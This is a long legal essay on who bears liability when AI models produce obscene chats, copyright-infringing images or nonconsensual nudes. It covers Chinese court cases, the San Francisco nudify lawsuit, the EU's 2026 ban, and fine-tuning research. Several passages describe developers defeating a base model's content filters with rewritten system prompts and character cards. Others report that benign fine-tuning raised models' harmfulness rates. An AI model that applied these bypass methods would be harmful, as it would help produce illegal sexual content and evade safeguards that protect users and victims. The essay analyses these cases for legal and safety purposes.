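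If the edited prompt led to sexual replies even to innocent messages, the users' part would hardly matter. If it did so only on request, and the model refused the same requests under the original prompt, both the makers and the users would have caused the replies. If the model complied just as often under the original prompt, Zhou would be right about the foreign models, and the first court's finding on causation would be hard to defend. Neither 刘 nor 扬子晚报, in reporting the final judgment, mentions a comparison of the model's replies under the two prompts.

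Zhou's point about the models also works against the defence. If a model readily writes sexual text, the prompts may have added less, but its deployer has more reason to check the replies before users see them.

It is easier to decide whether the makers created a risk that the law disapproves of. Wang's prompt, in a line that Zhou himself quoted to the press, described explicit sexual content as something to be expected. Emotional companionship is a lawful product and livelier conversation is a lawful aim, but neither explains that line. A deployer who writes it and then leaves the replies unchecked goes well beyond the permitted risk of running a chatbot that occasionally says something improper.

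The best argument for an intervening act is that the users chose what to type. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, told the *Beijing News* that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users to generate pornography. Yan questioned punishing helpers when nobody had charged the people they helped. His objection is serious if the users were the real producers. But the developers had written prompts that catered for such requests, so a user who made one brought about the risk the developers had created rather than a new one. The carelessly stored pesticide would be a closer comparison if a user had broken into the app and rewritten the prompts.

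Using AI does not protect someone from prosecution in China. IT之家's *利用 AI 将国漫角色改成情色形象，7 名“黄图画师”获刑* (2026) reports an unrelated case in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, where seven people were sentenced to between eight months and two years for using AI to turn comic characters into erotic images. They had run dozens of fan groups and sold the pictures. Alien Chat's users were customers talking in private, which may be why they were not taken to court.

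Zhou asked whether private chats had harmed the users. If the offence existed only to protect them, their consent would be a strong defence, much like the free choice of the drug dealer's customer. An analyst whom the South China Morning Post did not name said the harm was the disruption of public order, which would make the users' consent irrelevant. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom Cao quotes, stressed the health of users, especially minors. If a court took protecting their health to be the purpose, it would want to know how many minors used the app, but the reported figures cover customers and fees, not ages. The answer to the fourth question therefore depends on which purpose the court chooses, and the offence is broad enough to allow several.

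The press reports mention no charge against the foreign company that developed the model. Although the company was a but-for cause of the harm, supplying a general-purpose model with restrictions on sexual content looks like a permitted risk. The first court said that Alien Chat's makers had bypassed such restrictions. If Zhou is right that the models were prone to sexual replies, there may have been less to bypass, and the developer's own care becomes an issue. A lack of care by the developer would still not excuse the makers. They could fairly answer a complaint about the base model's training data by saying that they did not develop the model, but the court convicted them over prompts they had written themselves.

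### The missing registration and security assessment

The makers had also run the app without carrying out a security assessment or filing with the cyberspace authorities, both required by the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Seven government bodies issued the Measures on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August (李, 2024, *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*). Zhou argued that Alien Chat was already running by then and that such technology takes time to refine. That accounts for the app's first two months, but it ran for about eight more, and the court found that the makers, as industry insiders, knew of the Measures.

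But the duty to register may not have been meant to prevent obscene chats, since an unregistered app with innocent replies would have breached it just as badly. If registration mainly tells the authorities who is running which service, the breach resembles the skipped privacy review in the health-app example.

The security assessment is arguably more relevant to the obscene replies. Cao describes national rules that forbid providers to generate pornographic content and require them to act when it appears. If the assessment is meant to check whether a service can comply with these rules, then preventing obscene replies is one of its purposes. Zhu Wei, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, seems to read the duties this way, because Zhu concluded from the case that providers need to register.

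Even then, an assessment might not have changed anything. The makers kept revising their prompts, so an assessor would have seen only the version in use on the day of the assessment. Someone willing to bypass a model's restrictions could also have submitted a mild prompt and replaced it later.

The makers' failure to review the model's replies is a much stronger reason to attribute the chats to them. The purpose of such a review is hard to dispute, and proper checks would have caught obscene chats whatever the prompt was that week. The missing paperwork shows how the makers regarded their obligations, but it adds little to the case that the chats were their doing.

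China has since written rules specifically for apps like this one. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe interim measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, which focus mainly on how such systems can draw people in emotionally. Breaking a duty aimed at emotional dependence would not by itself make a company responsible for obscene replies. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for leaving it unclear which parties they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This could settle in advance which duties fall on an app's maker and which fall on the supplier of its model.

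### The Zhejiang image case

In September 2026, news spread of six convictions in Yuyao, another city in Zhejiang, and 千龙网's *“越狱”AI大模型造黄，研发人员获刑冤不冤？* (2026) asked whether the developers had been wronged. The facts leave less room for doubt than those in Shanghai. According to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a programmer named Zheng, who had worked on AI at a large Chinese game company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build a similar one for profit.

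Zheng and five others rewrote system prompts and used other techniques to get past a base model's filters. They added an image generator and set up character cards that steered the conversation. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers paid for sexual text and then spent credits on pictures.

Before police arrested the six in September 2025, the service had produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and had taken in about $24,000. Examiners judged over 9,000 of 12,500 randomly chosen stills obscene, or more than 70 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the sampled chats in Shanghai. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

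The defendants, too, had argued that users chose the characters and typed the commands. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output and had directly caused it by their conduct. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, added that "technical neutrality" does not protect developers who tamper with a model's safety mechanisms.

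Responsibility cannot depend only on control over a framework, because the base model's developer also built a framework within which everyone else acted. The developer and the six differed in what they did about the risk. Zhu Zhanglin pointed out that generative models usually come with content filters and are not criminal tools in themselves. The six had spent months defeating those filters, and so created the risk themselves.

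Zhu Zhanglin thought courts should distinguish mass generation from generation on request, and open circulation from closed exchanges, when sentencing. Zhu also thought they should give less weight to totals that are high only because AI produces so much so easily. These considerations seem to favour the makers of Alien Chat, yet one of them received a longer sentence than any defendant in Yuyao. This may be partly because Alien Chat took in about twenty times as much money.

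Both courts could treat the users' role as minor because users had only picked characters and typed messages. That reasoning is harder to apply when users fine-tune the model themselves, as they did in the Chinese copyright cases over image models.

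## Ultraman and Medusa: users who fine-tuned image models on a shared platform

Users played a larger part in two Chinese copyright cases with nearly the same technical facts. In each, a user uploaded pictures of a well-known character to an image-generation platform, used them to train a LoRA on one of the platform's base models, and published the LoRA. Other people then used it to generate copies of the character. A court in Hangzhou held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement, while courts in Shanghai held only the user liable.

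The users in these cases were the fine-tuners. Each platform was the deployer and also hosted the fine-tuning, so it could check and remove what users published.

### The two platforms

The Hangzhou case concerned Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science-fiction franchise, and an AI platform. *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (Chen, 2025) translates the platform's name as Tentacle AI. Users trained a LoRA by choosing a base model, uploading pictures of Ultraman and adjusting the training settings. Anyone could then generate Ultraman pictures by selecting a base model, adding the LoRA and typing a prompt. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, the platform argued that it had only integrated other people's open-source models and that users had supplied the pictures.

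The rights holder asked for 300,000 yuan. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded 30,000 (about $4,200) and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs. It refused to order deletion of everything connected with Ultraman, because users could lawfully study or enjoy pictures they kept private. The rights holder appealed, also seeking a finding of unfair competition, and lost on 30 December 2024. The appeal focused on that claim, so the detailed reasoning about the platform's fault comes from the first court.

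Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Chinese animated series based on a web novel. A user named Li took twenty-odd pictures of her from the series, trained two LoRAs on them, and published and sold the results. In November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan, including 20,000 for the rights holder's enforcement costs. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the ruling on 29 April 2026, according to *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026).

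The law firm Hogan Lovells and the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* describe what the two platforms had done:

| | Hangzhou (Ultraman) | Shanghai (Medusa) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Infringing pictures and LoRAs on the homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" | A section for anime; the rights holder alleged that the platform recommended infringing LoRAs |
| Income | Memberships and points, with rewards for users who published models | Not among the reported reasons |
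| Precautions before the lawsuit | A user agreement disclaiming any review; no clearly visible complaint channel | Notices to users, a complaint channel and a check before publication |
| Response to the lawsuit | Blocked some content and began checking for infringement | Removed the Medusa LoRAs and updated its filters |
| Who was liable | The platform, for 30,000 yuan | The user, for 50,000 yuan |

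### What made the difference

In November 2026 Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Jinshan court, explained the Medusa ruling as an application of China's "safe harbour" rule for online platforms. Under this rule, a platform does not have to pay compensation if it promptly removes infringing material after notice from the rights holder, as 上观新闻 reported in *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026).

The Hangzhou platform also blocked material once it learned of the lawsuit, so quick removal cannot be the whole explanation. The Hangzhou court held this against the platform, reasoning that if it could block the material then, it could have done so earlier. The more important differences arose before either rights holder sued.

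The Hangzhou platform had much better reason to know what its users were doing. The court accepted that a platform has no general duty to check everything users upload, but it asked whether this platform should have noticed. Ultraman is famous, the LoRAs' cover pictures showed him, and the LoRAs appeared on the platform's homepage. An operator can hardly claim to have overlooked models it recommends, even if it could easily miss one among thousands of others.

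By contrast, the Shanghai appeal court thought that deciding whether Li's pictures were substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgement, so ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement. This is less convincing if it means that Medusa was obscure. A Chinese press report reproduced in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* says *Battle Through the Heavens* was the first novel on its website to pass 100 million clicks. The animated series topped Tencent Video's chart of paid programmes in the first half of 2025. But the name may have made detection harder, because a keyword filter for "Medusa" would also catch pictures of the figure from Greek myth, whereas "Ultraman" refers to one franchise.

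The platforms' promotion of the characters is harder to compare. According to *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the rights holder alleged that the Shanghai platform had hosted and recommended several LoRAs of characters from the same series. If the court had accepted that the platform chose to promote them, the two cases would have looked much more alike. A section for anime is weaker evidence of promotion, since many anime pictures don't copy anyone's character. The lawyer Cheng Nian told the press that a platform could become a content producer if it opened sections for particular characters or designed its service to steer users towards them.

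The Hangzhou court also counted the platform's income against it. Membership fees alone are weak evidence that a platform wants infringing pictures, because customers pay the same fees for lawful ones. The rewards for publishing models are better evidence, since they encouraged users to spread their LoRAs. The platform offered these rewards while telling users that it would not review what they published.

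The Shanghai platform's precautions did not stop Li, whose models passed an automated check before publication. But the courts required reasonable care and did not treat one failure as proof of carelessness. A platform with a working complaint channel and an imperfect filter was therefore in a better position than one that had announced it would not check what users published.

The Hangzhou court thought that ordinary image generation was too unpredictable for a platform to foresee each result. A LoRA trained on one character reproduces that character reliably, so infringement is easier to foresee and prevent. This helps to explain why platforms that host fine-tuning should have a duty to look for infringing models, but not why only one platform breached that duty, since the reasoning applies equally to both.

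### The Guangzhou service that had trained nothing

In February 2024, some months before the first Hangzhou judgment, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website called Tab directly liable for pictures of Ultraman. A visitor typed a request such as "generate an Ultraman", and the site produced a picture using another company's model, with no fine-tuning by users.

The operator argued that it had obtained the model from a third party and not trained it, according to The Fashion Law's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform*. It also pointed out that it had blocked various keywords related to Ultraman. The court still found that the operator had copied and adapted the character without permission. It awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered the operator to take further technical measures, such as keyword filtering, to prevent more copies.

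Lawyers read the ruling differently. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, see signs of strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. On their reading, producing infringing pictures was enough to make the site's operator liable, and the court considered the operator's care only when it assessed damages. 蔡 and 邱 place more weight on the operator's control over the pictures, even though the operator merely called another company's model. On either reading, a deployer cannot escape liability by showing that someone else trained the model.

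The result fits the Hangzhou case better than the talk of strict liability suggests. On Tentacle AI, a model learned what Ultraman looked like from pictures that users supplied. Tab's visitors supplied only his name, so his face and costume must have come from the service and the model behind it. Tab's operator had chosen that model and offered its pictures to the public, so it played a much larger part in the copying than a platform that only hosts a user's LoRA.

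The result was still strict for Tab's operator, which had neither asked for a picture of Ultraman nor trained the model to draw one. The makers of Alien Chat, by contrast, had written the prompts for which the court convicted them. But civil liability for 10,000 yuan can reasonably require less personal fault than a prison sentence.

### The four questions applied

Li helped cause the infringing pictures, since nobody could have used the Medusa LoRAs if Li had not trained them. But the Shanghai appeal court did not think training alone infringed the right of reproduction. It described the LoRA as holding compressed statistical patterns rather than encoded copies of the pictures. In its view, copying took place only when a user prompted the LoRA and the output was substantially similar to the original.

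Another person's choice could therefore complete the infringement for which Li was liable. A LoRA made to draw Medusa creates the risk that people will use it to draw Medusa, and copyright exists to prevent unauthorised copies of this kind. One might call each prompt an intervening act, because users typed it freely, but the prompts led to the copying that Li had risked by publishing the models. The answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 therefore all point to Li. A user who trained the same LoRA but never generated or shared a picture would have a much stronger defence.

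The platforms were also but-for causes, because they supplied the training tools and the pages where users published their work. Running such a service looks like a permitted risk. According to the law firm CMS, Tentacle AI's operator argued that its tools had many lawful uses. The Hangzhou court did not forbid the service as a whole. The risk became legally disapproved when the platform promoted obvious copies without taking reasonable precautions.

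A user's free choice to infringe would not excuse either platform if it had failed to take reasonable steps against infringement. As in the pesticide example, people cannot rely on someone else's choice as a defence if they broke a rule meant to guard against it. The duty to take reasonable steps is such a rule, since platforms have it because users may upload other people's characters.

The same reasoning protects a platform that fulfils its duty. The Shanghai platform knew in general that users might infringe copyright, but it had taken reasonable precautions and removed the Medusa LoRAs promptly. Because it had not breached its duty, it was not responsible for Li's choice. The claim over the Vilnius shooting failed for a similar reason.

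A platform's legal position can change within weeks. If Tentacle AI had introduced its checks before the Ultraman LoRAs appeared but missed one, it would have had much the same defence as the Shanghai platform. If the Shanghai platform had ignored the rights holder's complaint, it could have become responsible for later copies, though not for those users had made before it knew of the problem.

Causation also matters, because a precaution is relevant only if it would have prevented some of the copies. A complaint button helps only after someone complains, and removing a LoRA does not delete the copies users have already downloaded. The strongest criticism of the Hangzhou platform is therefore that it failed to check its own homepage. Staff who looked would have found Ultraman there and could have removed the models before more people used them.

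The protective-purpose test can also distinguish between duties that a court lists together. In the Guangzhou case, the court found that the operator had no complaint channel, had not warned users about infringement and had not clearly labelled its pictures as AI-generated, according to Rouse's *The Guangzhou Internet Court Concludes First Instance Hearing* (2024). Complaint channels and warnings help prevent infringement. A label mainly tells viewers how a picture was made, and it does not stop a picture of Ultraman from being a copy. The missing labels would therefore resemble the health firm's skipped privacy review.

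The base model's developer has the strongest defence where a user's LoRA introduced the character. China IP Law Update reports that the Hangzhou court distinguished the platform, which adapted open-source models for customers and earned money from the results, from the models' providers, which supplied only a general technology. Supplying a general image model looks like a permitted risk, and the developer could not monitor the platform's homepage.

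Running the same prompts with and without the LoRA could test this defence in a particular case. If the base model can draw Ultraman without it, as the model behind Tab apparently could, the base model's training may have contributed to the harm, which would weaken the developer's defence.

None of the three rulings decides what such a developer owes. Hogan Lovells note that the Hangzhou court did not clearly divide responsibility between the platform and the other parties. According to the press report, the Shanghai platform also supplied the image model, so the company that avoided liability may have been both platform and developer. The video company iQIYI's January 2025 lawsuit against the developer MiniMax raises the issue more directly, because it concerns both the training of MiniMax's models and what they generate, according to Ran and colleagues.

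### What changes when the harm is an injury

Even within copyright, another court could weigh the same facts differently, because earlier judgments in China can inform later ones but do not bind them. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, see a consensus among the three regions that platforms are not directly liable when users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results. The Guangzhou ruling is consistent with that view only because Tab's visitors had uploaded nothing. MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) stresses the disagreement between Hangzhou and Shanghai.

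A court dealing with the health app would have better reasons to depart from these cases. Notice and removal work tolerably well for copyright because a rights holder can recognise a copy, complain and have it deleted, and money can make up for much of the loss in the meantime. The patient who followed the app's advice to rest could not complain until she had suffered lasting damage, and withdrawing the app the next morning would not have helped her.

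Infringement is also easier to see than a medical model's faults. The cover picture of an Ultraman LoRA shows the copied character, but nothing on the download page of a fine-tuned triage model shows that it misses heart attacks. If courts excused every platform that hosted a model without obvious faults, they would excuse most platforms that hosted dangerous medical models. Under a fairer rule for injury, a platform's liability would depend on whether it offered the model for medical use and, if so, what testing it had done or required.

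The rules on fault differ as well. Copying a protected character without permission can be unlawful in itself, so the Guangzhou court could find infringement before considering whether the operator had taken enough care. A patient harmed by bad medical advice would usually have to prove carelessness or rely on a separate rule on defective products, since advice is not unlawful merely because it is wrong.

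Chinese courts have since applied the copyright approach to other AI services. In November 2024, the top results for two television dramas on a company's retrieval-based AI search engine were links to pirated copies stored elsewhere. The company removed the links on the day the rights holder complained. Two Shanghai courts found it not liable, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the ruling as a model case, 北京日报 reports in *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？* (2026). The Supreme People's Court added that a search provider's duty of care should match its advantages in algorithms and data, which suggests that a large platform with good detection tools might have to do more than a small one.

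A ruling against the Chinese search company Baidu is more relevant to personal harm. Baidu's AI answers falsely stated that a Nanjing lawyer had been sentenced to three years in prison, and illustrated the claim with a photograph of the lawyer in court robes. The lawyer complained repeatedly, but Baidu never fully removed the false statements. Baidu argued that nobody could foresee such errors and that technology is neutral. According to 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), the courts found Baidu at fault but ordered only a written apology, because the technology was still young and Baidu had taken some remedial steps.

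Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, argued that the safe harbour could not protect Baidu because its AI had produced a new falsehood instead of passing on someone else's. The clinic chain would face the same difficulty, because neither its patient nor any outsider supplied the app's advice to rest.

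## Intimate-image apps built on open-weight models

The Hangzhou and Shanghai platforms could inspect and remove the models their users had trained, but nobody upstream can do this once someone has downloaded an open-weight image model and retrained it on their own computer. Developers of "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, have exploited this lack of control. The harm is also far more serious than that of copying a cartoon character, because the victim is a real person and the pictures can resurface years after a website closes.

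### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024 David Chiu, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of some of the most popular nudify sites. His *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), filed in March, names five companies and five individuals in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China. Chiu alleges that people visited the sites hundreds of millions of times in a year, and that several sites also produced images of children. Two of the sites claimed to require the consent of the person in the photograph, but Chiu alleges that their operator accepted any picture and checked nothing.

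Chiu says that several companies released image models as open source, other people fine-tuned them until they were highly effective at producing pornography, and website operators built simple upload pages for the resulting models. He names the operators but not the models or the fine-tuners, and no base model developer is among the named defendants. LegalReader reports that Karun Tilak, one of Chiu's deputies, said it was unclear which programs the sites used. Tilak suggested that technologies like Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from Stability AI, could be involved.

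If investigators don't know the base model, they cannot use paired testing, so they cannot tell whether the original model could already produce realistic nudes or whether a fine-tuner added that ability.

The operators' responsibility is easier to judge. Chiu sued them under California's law on unfair business practices, alleging that they broke state and federal laws on such images and aided and abetted their customers. If the allegations are true, the operators cannot blame their customers, who were using the sites as advertised.

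In May 2025 the court approved an agreed judgment and permanent injunction against one company, Briver LLC. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), ten of the most-visited sites were offline or inaccessible in California by early June, with help from some domain registrars and registries. Chiu later told Indicator, in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that a second defendant had settled and that 11 sites had closed, at least in California. He expected default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three companies. His office was still trying to serve the defendant in China. Settlements and default judgments don't show how a court would judge the base model developer's role.

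### The general-purpose argument

A developer facing such a lawsuit would probably argue that it made a general-purpose tool. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a general reluctance to hold the creators of such systems liable for downstream harm when the systems have substantial lawful uses. Many uses are also hard or impossible for them to foresee.

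Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this appeal to generality intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's harmless uses should outweigh its harmful ones. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI. If generality excuses a developer only in some circumstances, the developer has to show why it does so for the harm in question, and listing the model's other uses is not enough.

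Under the risk-creation test, a developer might show this by establishing that it could not have foreseen the use, or that it could not have prevented the use without spoiling lawful ones. Developers can no longer credibly claim that they did not foresee nudify apps. The press reports Chiu cites include a September 2022 *Wired* article about an uncensored image tool, and by late 2026 any developer of image models must know about the problem.

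Preventing misuse is a more serious difficulty. A developer that removed every nude from its training images would also make the model worse at medical illustration and life drawing, and a fine-tuner could restore some of what was removed. A court deciding how much care was reasonable would have to weigh those drawbacks.

Widder, Nafus and Dabbish (2022) interviewed open-source deepfake developers about their own responsibility. Ehmke, in *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, lists the four defences the developers gave. One was that technology is just a tool, like a hammer. The comparison is weak because a toolmaker cannot make a hammer that drives nails but is bad at breaking skulls, whereas the developer of an image model chooses its training pictures and can test what it draws. Another was that the technology was inevitable. If this means that somebody else would have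 released a similar model anyway, it does not excuse the developer, just as a motorist who hits someone is not excused because the next car would have hit the victim.

A developer can better argue that some abuse of open models is a permitted risk, one that society accepts for the models' benefits, just as it accepts some stabbings because kitchen knives are useful. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, credit open models with increasing accountability, innovation and competition and with enabling critical safety research. They also point out that people can misuse hosted models too.

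The developer could add that it has no control after release. That is a good reason not to demand that it monitor strangers' computers, but it should still have to take precautions before release. A manufacturer that knows it can never recall a product should check it more carefully before selling it. According to Chiu's complaint, even where developers added safeguards to newer releases, the older ones and their pornographic offshoots kept circulating.

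Srikumar and colleagues describe what each party could do about intimate images. Developers can screen their training data, and both developers and fine-tuners can add content filters. Websites that host models can act against models tailored to produce such images, and app makers can build in detection and a way for people to report abuse. Srikumar and colleagues warn that licence terms forbidding this use may achieve little because they are hard to enforce. These are recommendations, so a developer that ignores them has not necessarily broken any law.

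### The duty created by the EU's 2026 ban

As in the pesticide example, a person's deliberate choice to make an illegal image normally breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm, unless the developer breached a duty meant to guard against such misuse. The general duty of care might be such a duty, but a court would first have to decide that it extends to stopping strangers from deliberately abusing a modified model.

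Scholars disagree about whether lawmakers should spell out the duty. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky propose shifting liability to the companies that develop and deploy the technology, to push them to include basic safety measures. They stress that user-friendly products now let even young children do serious harm. This supports liability for app makers more strongly than for the developer of a model that is hard to use without an app.

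*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general common-law rules are already adequate for new technology, and that special rules entrench established companies and discourage experiments. The general rules may well be adequate against someone who runs a nudify site, but they are much less certain to make the base model's developer liable, because someone else's deliberate wrongdoing comes between the developer and the victim.

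The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions. A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

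- Generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

Authorities must take foreseeable misuse into account when they judge the safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, give examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard is slightly looser than "reliably prevent", and developers will no doubt rely on the difference.

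The provider must take corrective measures when people get round a safeguard, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The recitals mention open-source release as an example of a distribution method. A developer therefore need not recall copies that it cannot reach, but the recitals do not exempt it from building in safeguards before release.

The ban supplies the kind of duty that was missing, so a provider that breaches it cannot treat foreseeable misuse as an intervening act. The protective-purpose test is unusually easy to apply because, according to the recitals, the ban exists to protect women, children and others from this form of sexual violence. The regulation leaves to other law whether a victim can claim compensation for a breach.

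A base model developer still has two ways to argue that the ban does not apply to it. One is that the ban covers AI systems, which the regulation elsewhere distinguishes from the general-purpose models they are built on. A company that published only weights could say that it released a model and somebody else made the system. The reference to open-source releases shows that lawmakers expected the ban to cover some open releases, but not that these included bare weights. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had also supplied a program or web page for using the model.

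The developer could also rely on the words "significant technical modification". If a nudify operator had to train the model on thousands of new pictures before it worked, that looks significant and would probably take the original developer outside the ban. It is less clear whether the modification is significant if the operator only had to add a small LoRA file that a stranger had published, because this takes little effort but the file may contain most of what the model needed to learn. Neither the article nor the recitals settle the point. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

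Lawmakers can avoid the problem by regulating the model itself. Williams and colleagues note that the British government's Crime and Policing Bill included an offence aimed at AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. An offence of that kind can apply to a fine-tuner who uploads a dangerous model but never runs a website. It doesn't apply to the developer of an ordinary base model, since nobody optimised that model for abuse.

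### When the base model developer is responsible

Suppose a developer releases a general image model before anyone has reported this kind of abuse, and after sensible tests show no sign of it. A stranger then fine-tunes the model to make fake nude images of people. The developer helped to cause these images but is not responsible for them, because it took a permitted risk and the stranger's deliberate act created a new one.

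That defence weakens as reports of abuse arrive. Releasing a second version is a new act, and a court would judge it by what the developer knew at the time. Leaving the first version available for download is harder to classify, but the developer can at least take it down. The developer should not be responsible for copies that people downloaded before it had any reason to act.

Suppose the developer knows that dozens of nudify sites run on its first version. Its engineers can screen the training pictures in a way that would make the second version much worse at generating realistic nudes, with little effect on other uses. The developer skips the screening to save time. With such clear signs of wrongdoing, it can no longer rely on others to behave responsibly. In the EU, it may also have broken the new ban, if its release counts as a system and the abuse requires no significant modification.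 Elsewhere, a claimant would have to persuade a court that the general duty of care extends this far. That argument is reasonable when the precaution imposes little burden and the harm is both grave and well known.

The claimant would then have to show that screening would have made a difference. Investigators could test this by applying the operator's fine-tuning to a screened and an unscreened copy of the model. The developer's carelessness helped cause the pictures if the screened copy produced only blurred figures that no customer would pay for, but not if both copies produced equally convincing nudes.

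Even then, the developer could reply that the operator would have kept using the first version. If the first release was lawful, this argument is stronger than the usual one that a rival would have supplied a similar model, because the operator would have been using a model that nobody was wrong to release. The argument would fail if the operator's customers came for realism that only the second version could offer.

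A developer that trains its model on sexual content has fewer excuses if users misuse it, although such training is not unlawful in itself. The EU ban does not cover material that depicts no identifiable person, and it permits intimate images made with the depicted person's explicit consent. A company could therefore offer a model for erotic pictures of invented adults. But it would know that the model was good at generating nudity and that some users would upload photographs of people they knew, so it would need strong safeguards against that use. For a system intended to make intimate images of real people, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Telling users to obtain consent, as the two San Francisco sites allegedly did, would not be enough.

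Promotion removes most of the remaining doubt. If a developer advertises its model as a way to see a colleague naked, a customer who uses it that way brings about the very risk the developer created. No intervening act separates them, just as none separated Li from the people who used the Medusa LoRA to draw Medusa. The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuner who publishes a model for undressing people, even if other companies run all the websites. How much the original developer knew then affects only that developer's responsibility, not the fine-tuner's.

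### Enforcing the ban

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the San Francisco case suggests that enforcement will be slow. Chiu needed about seven months after first suing to identify the owners of some sites, several of whom were abroad.

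The fines may worry large companies more than typical site operators. The maximum is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A small operator with an annual turnover of 10 million euros would risk at most 700,000 euros under this rule.

The ban also covers only some of the people who use the sites. A deployer, as the Act defines the term, breaks the ban by using a system in order to make the banned material, whether or not the system had safeguards, but not by generating it accidentally. A pupil who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is not a professional user and would usually fall under other laws, such as national criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

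Victims who cannot find the operator, or cannot collect money from one abroad, have a practical reason to sue the base model developer, which has a known address and usually more money. Being easier to find and having more money does not make the developer responsible under either the risk-creation test or the protective-purpose test, so the claim would still depend on what the developer knew at release and which safeguards it left out.

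## Experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards

A fine-tuner can make a model more dangerous by accident, unlike the operators of nudify sites, who wanted models that would do harm. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence, and fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold this training. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly found that even harmless new data can weaken the refusals. In such cases a court has to ask what the fine-tuner and the developer should have foreseen, tested and told each other, because it cannot point to intent as the Shanghai court did with the makers of Alien Chat.

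### Harmless training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary public datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests based on uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

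| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions and answers) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so carelessness does not explain these results. Training in larger steps generally weakened the safeguards further. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only to about 20 per cent, still far above the original 5.5 per cent.

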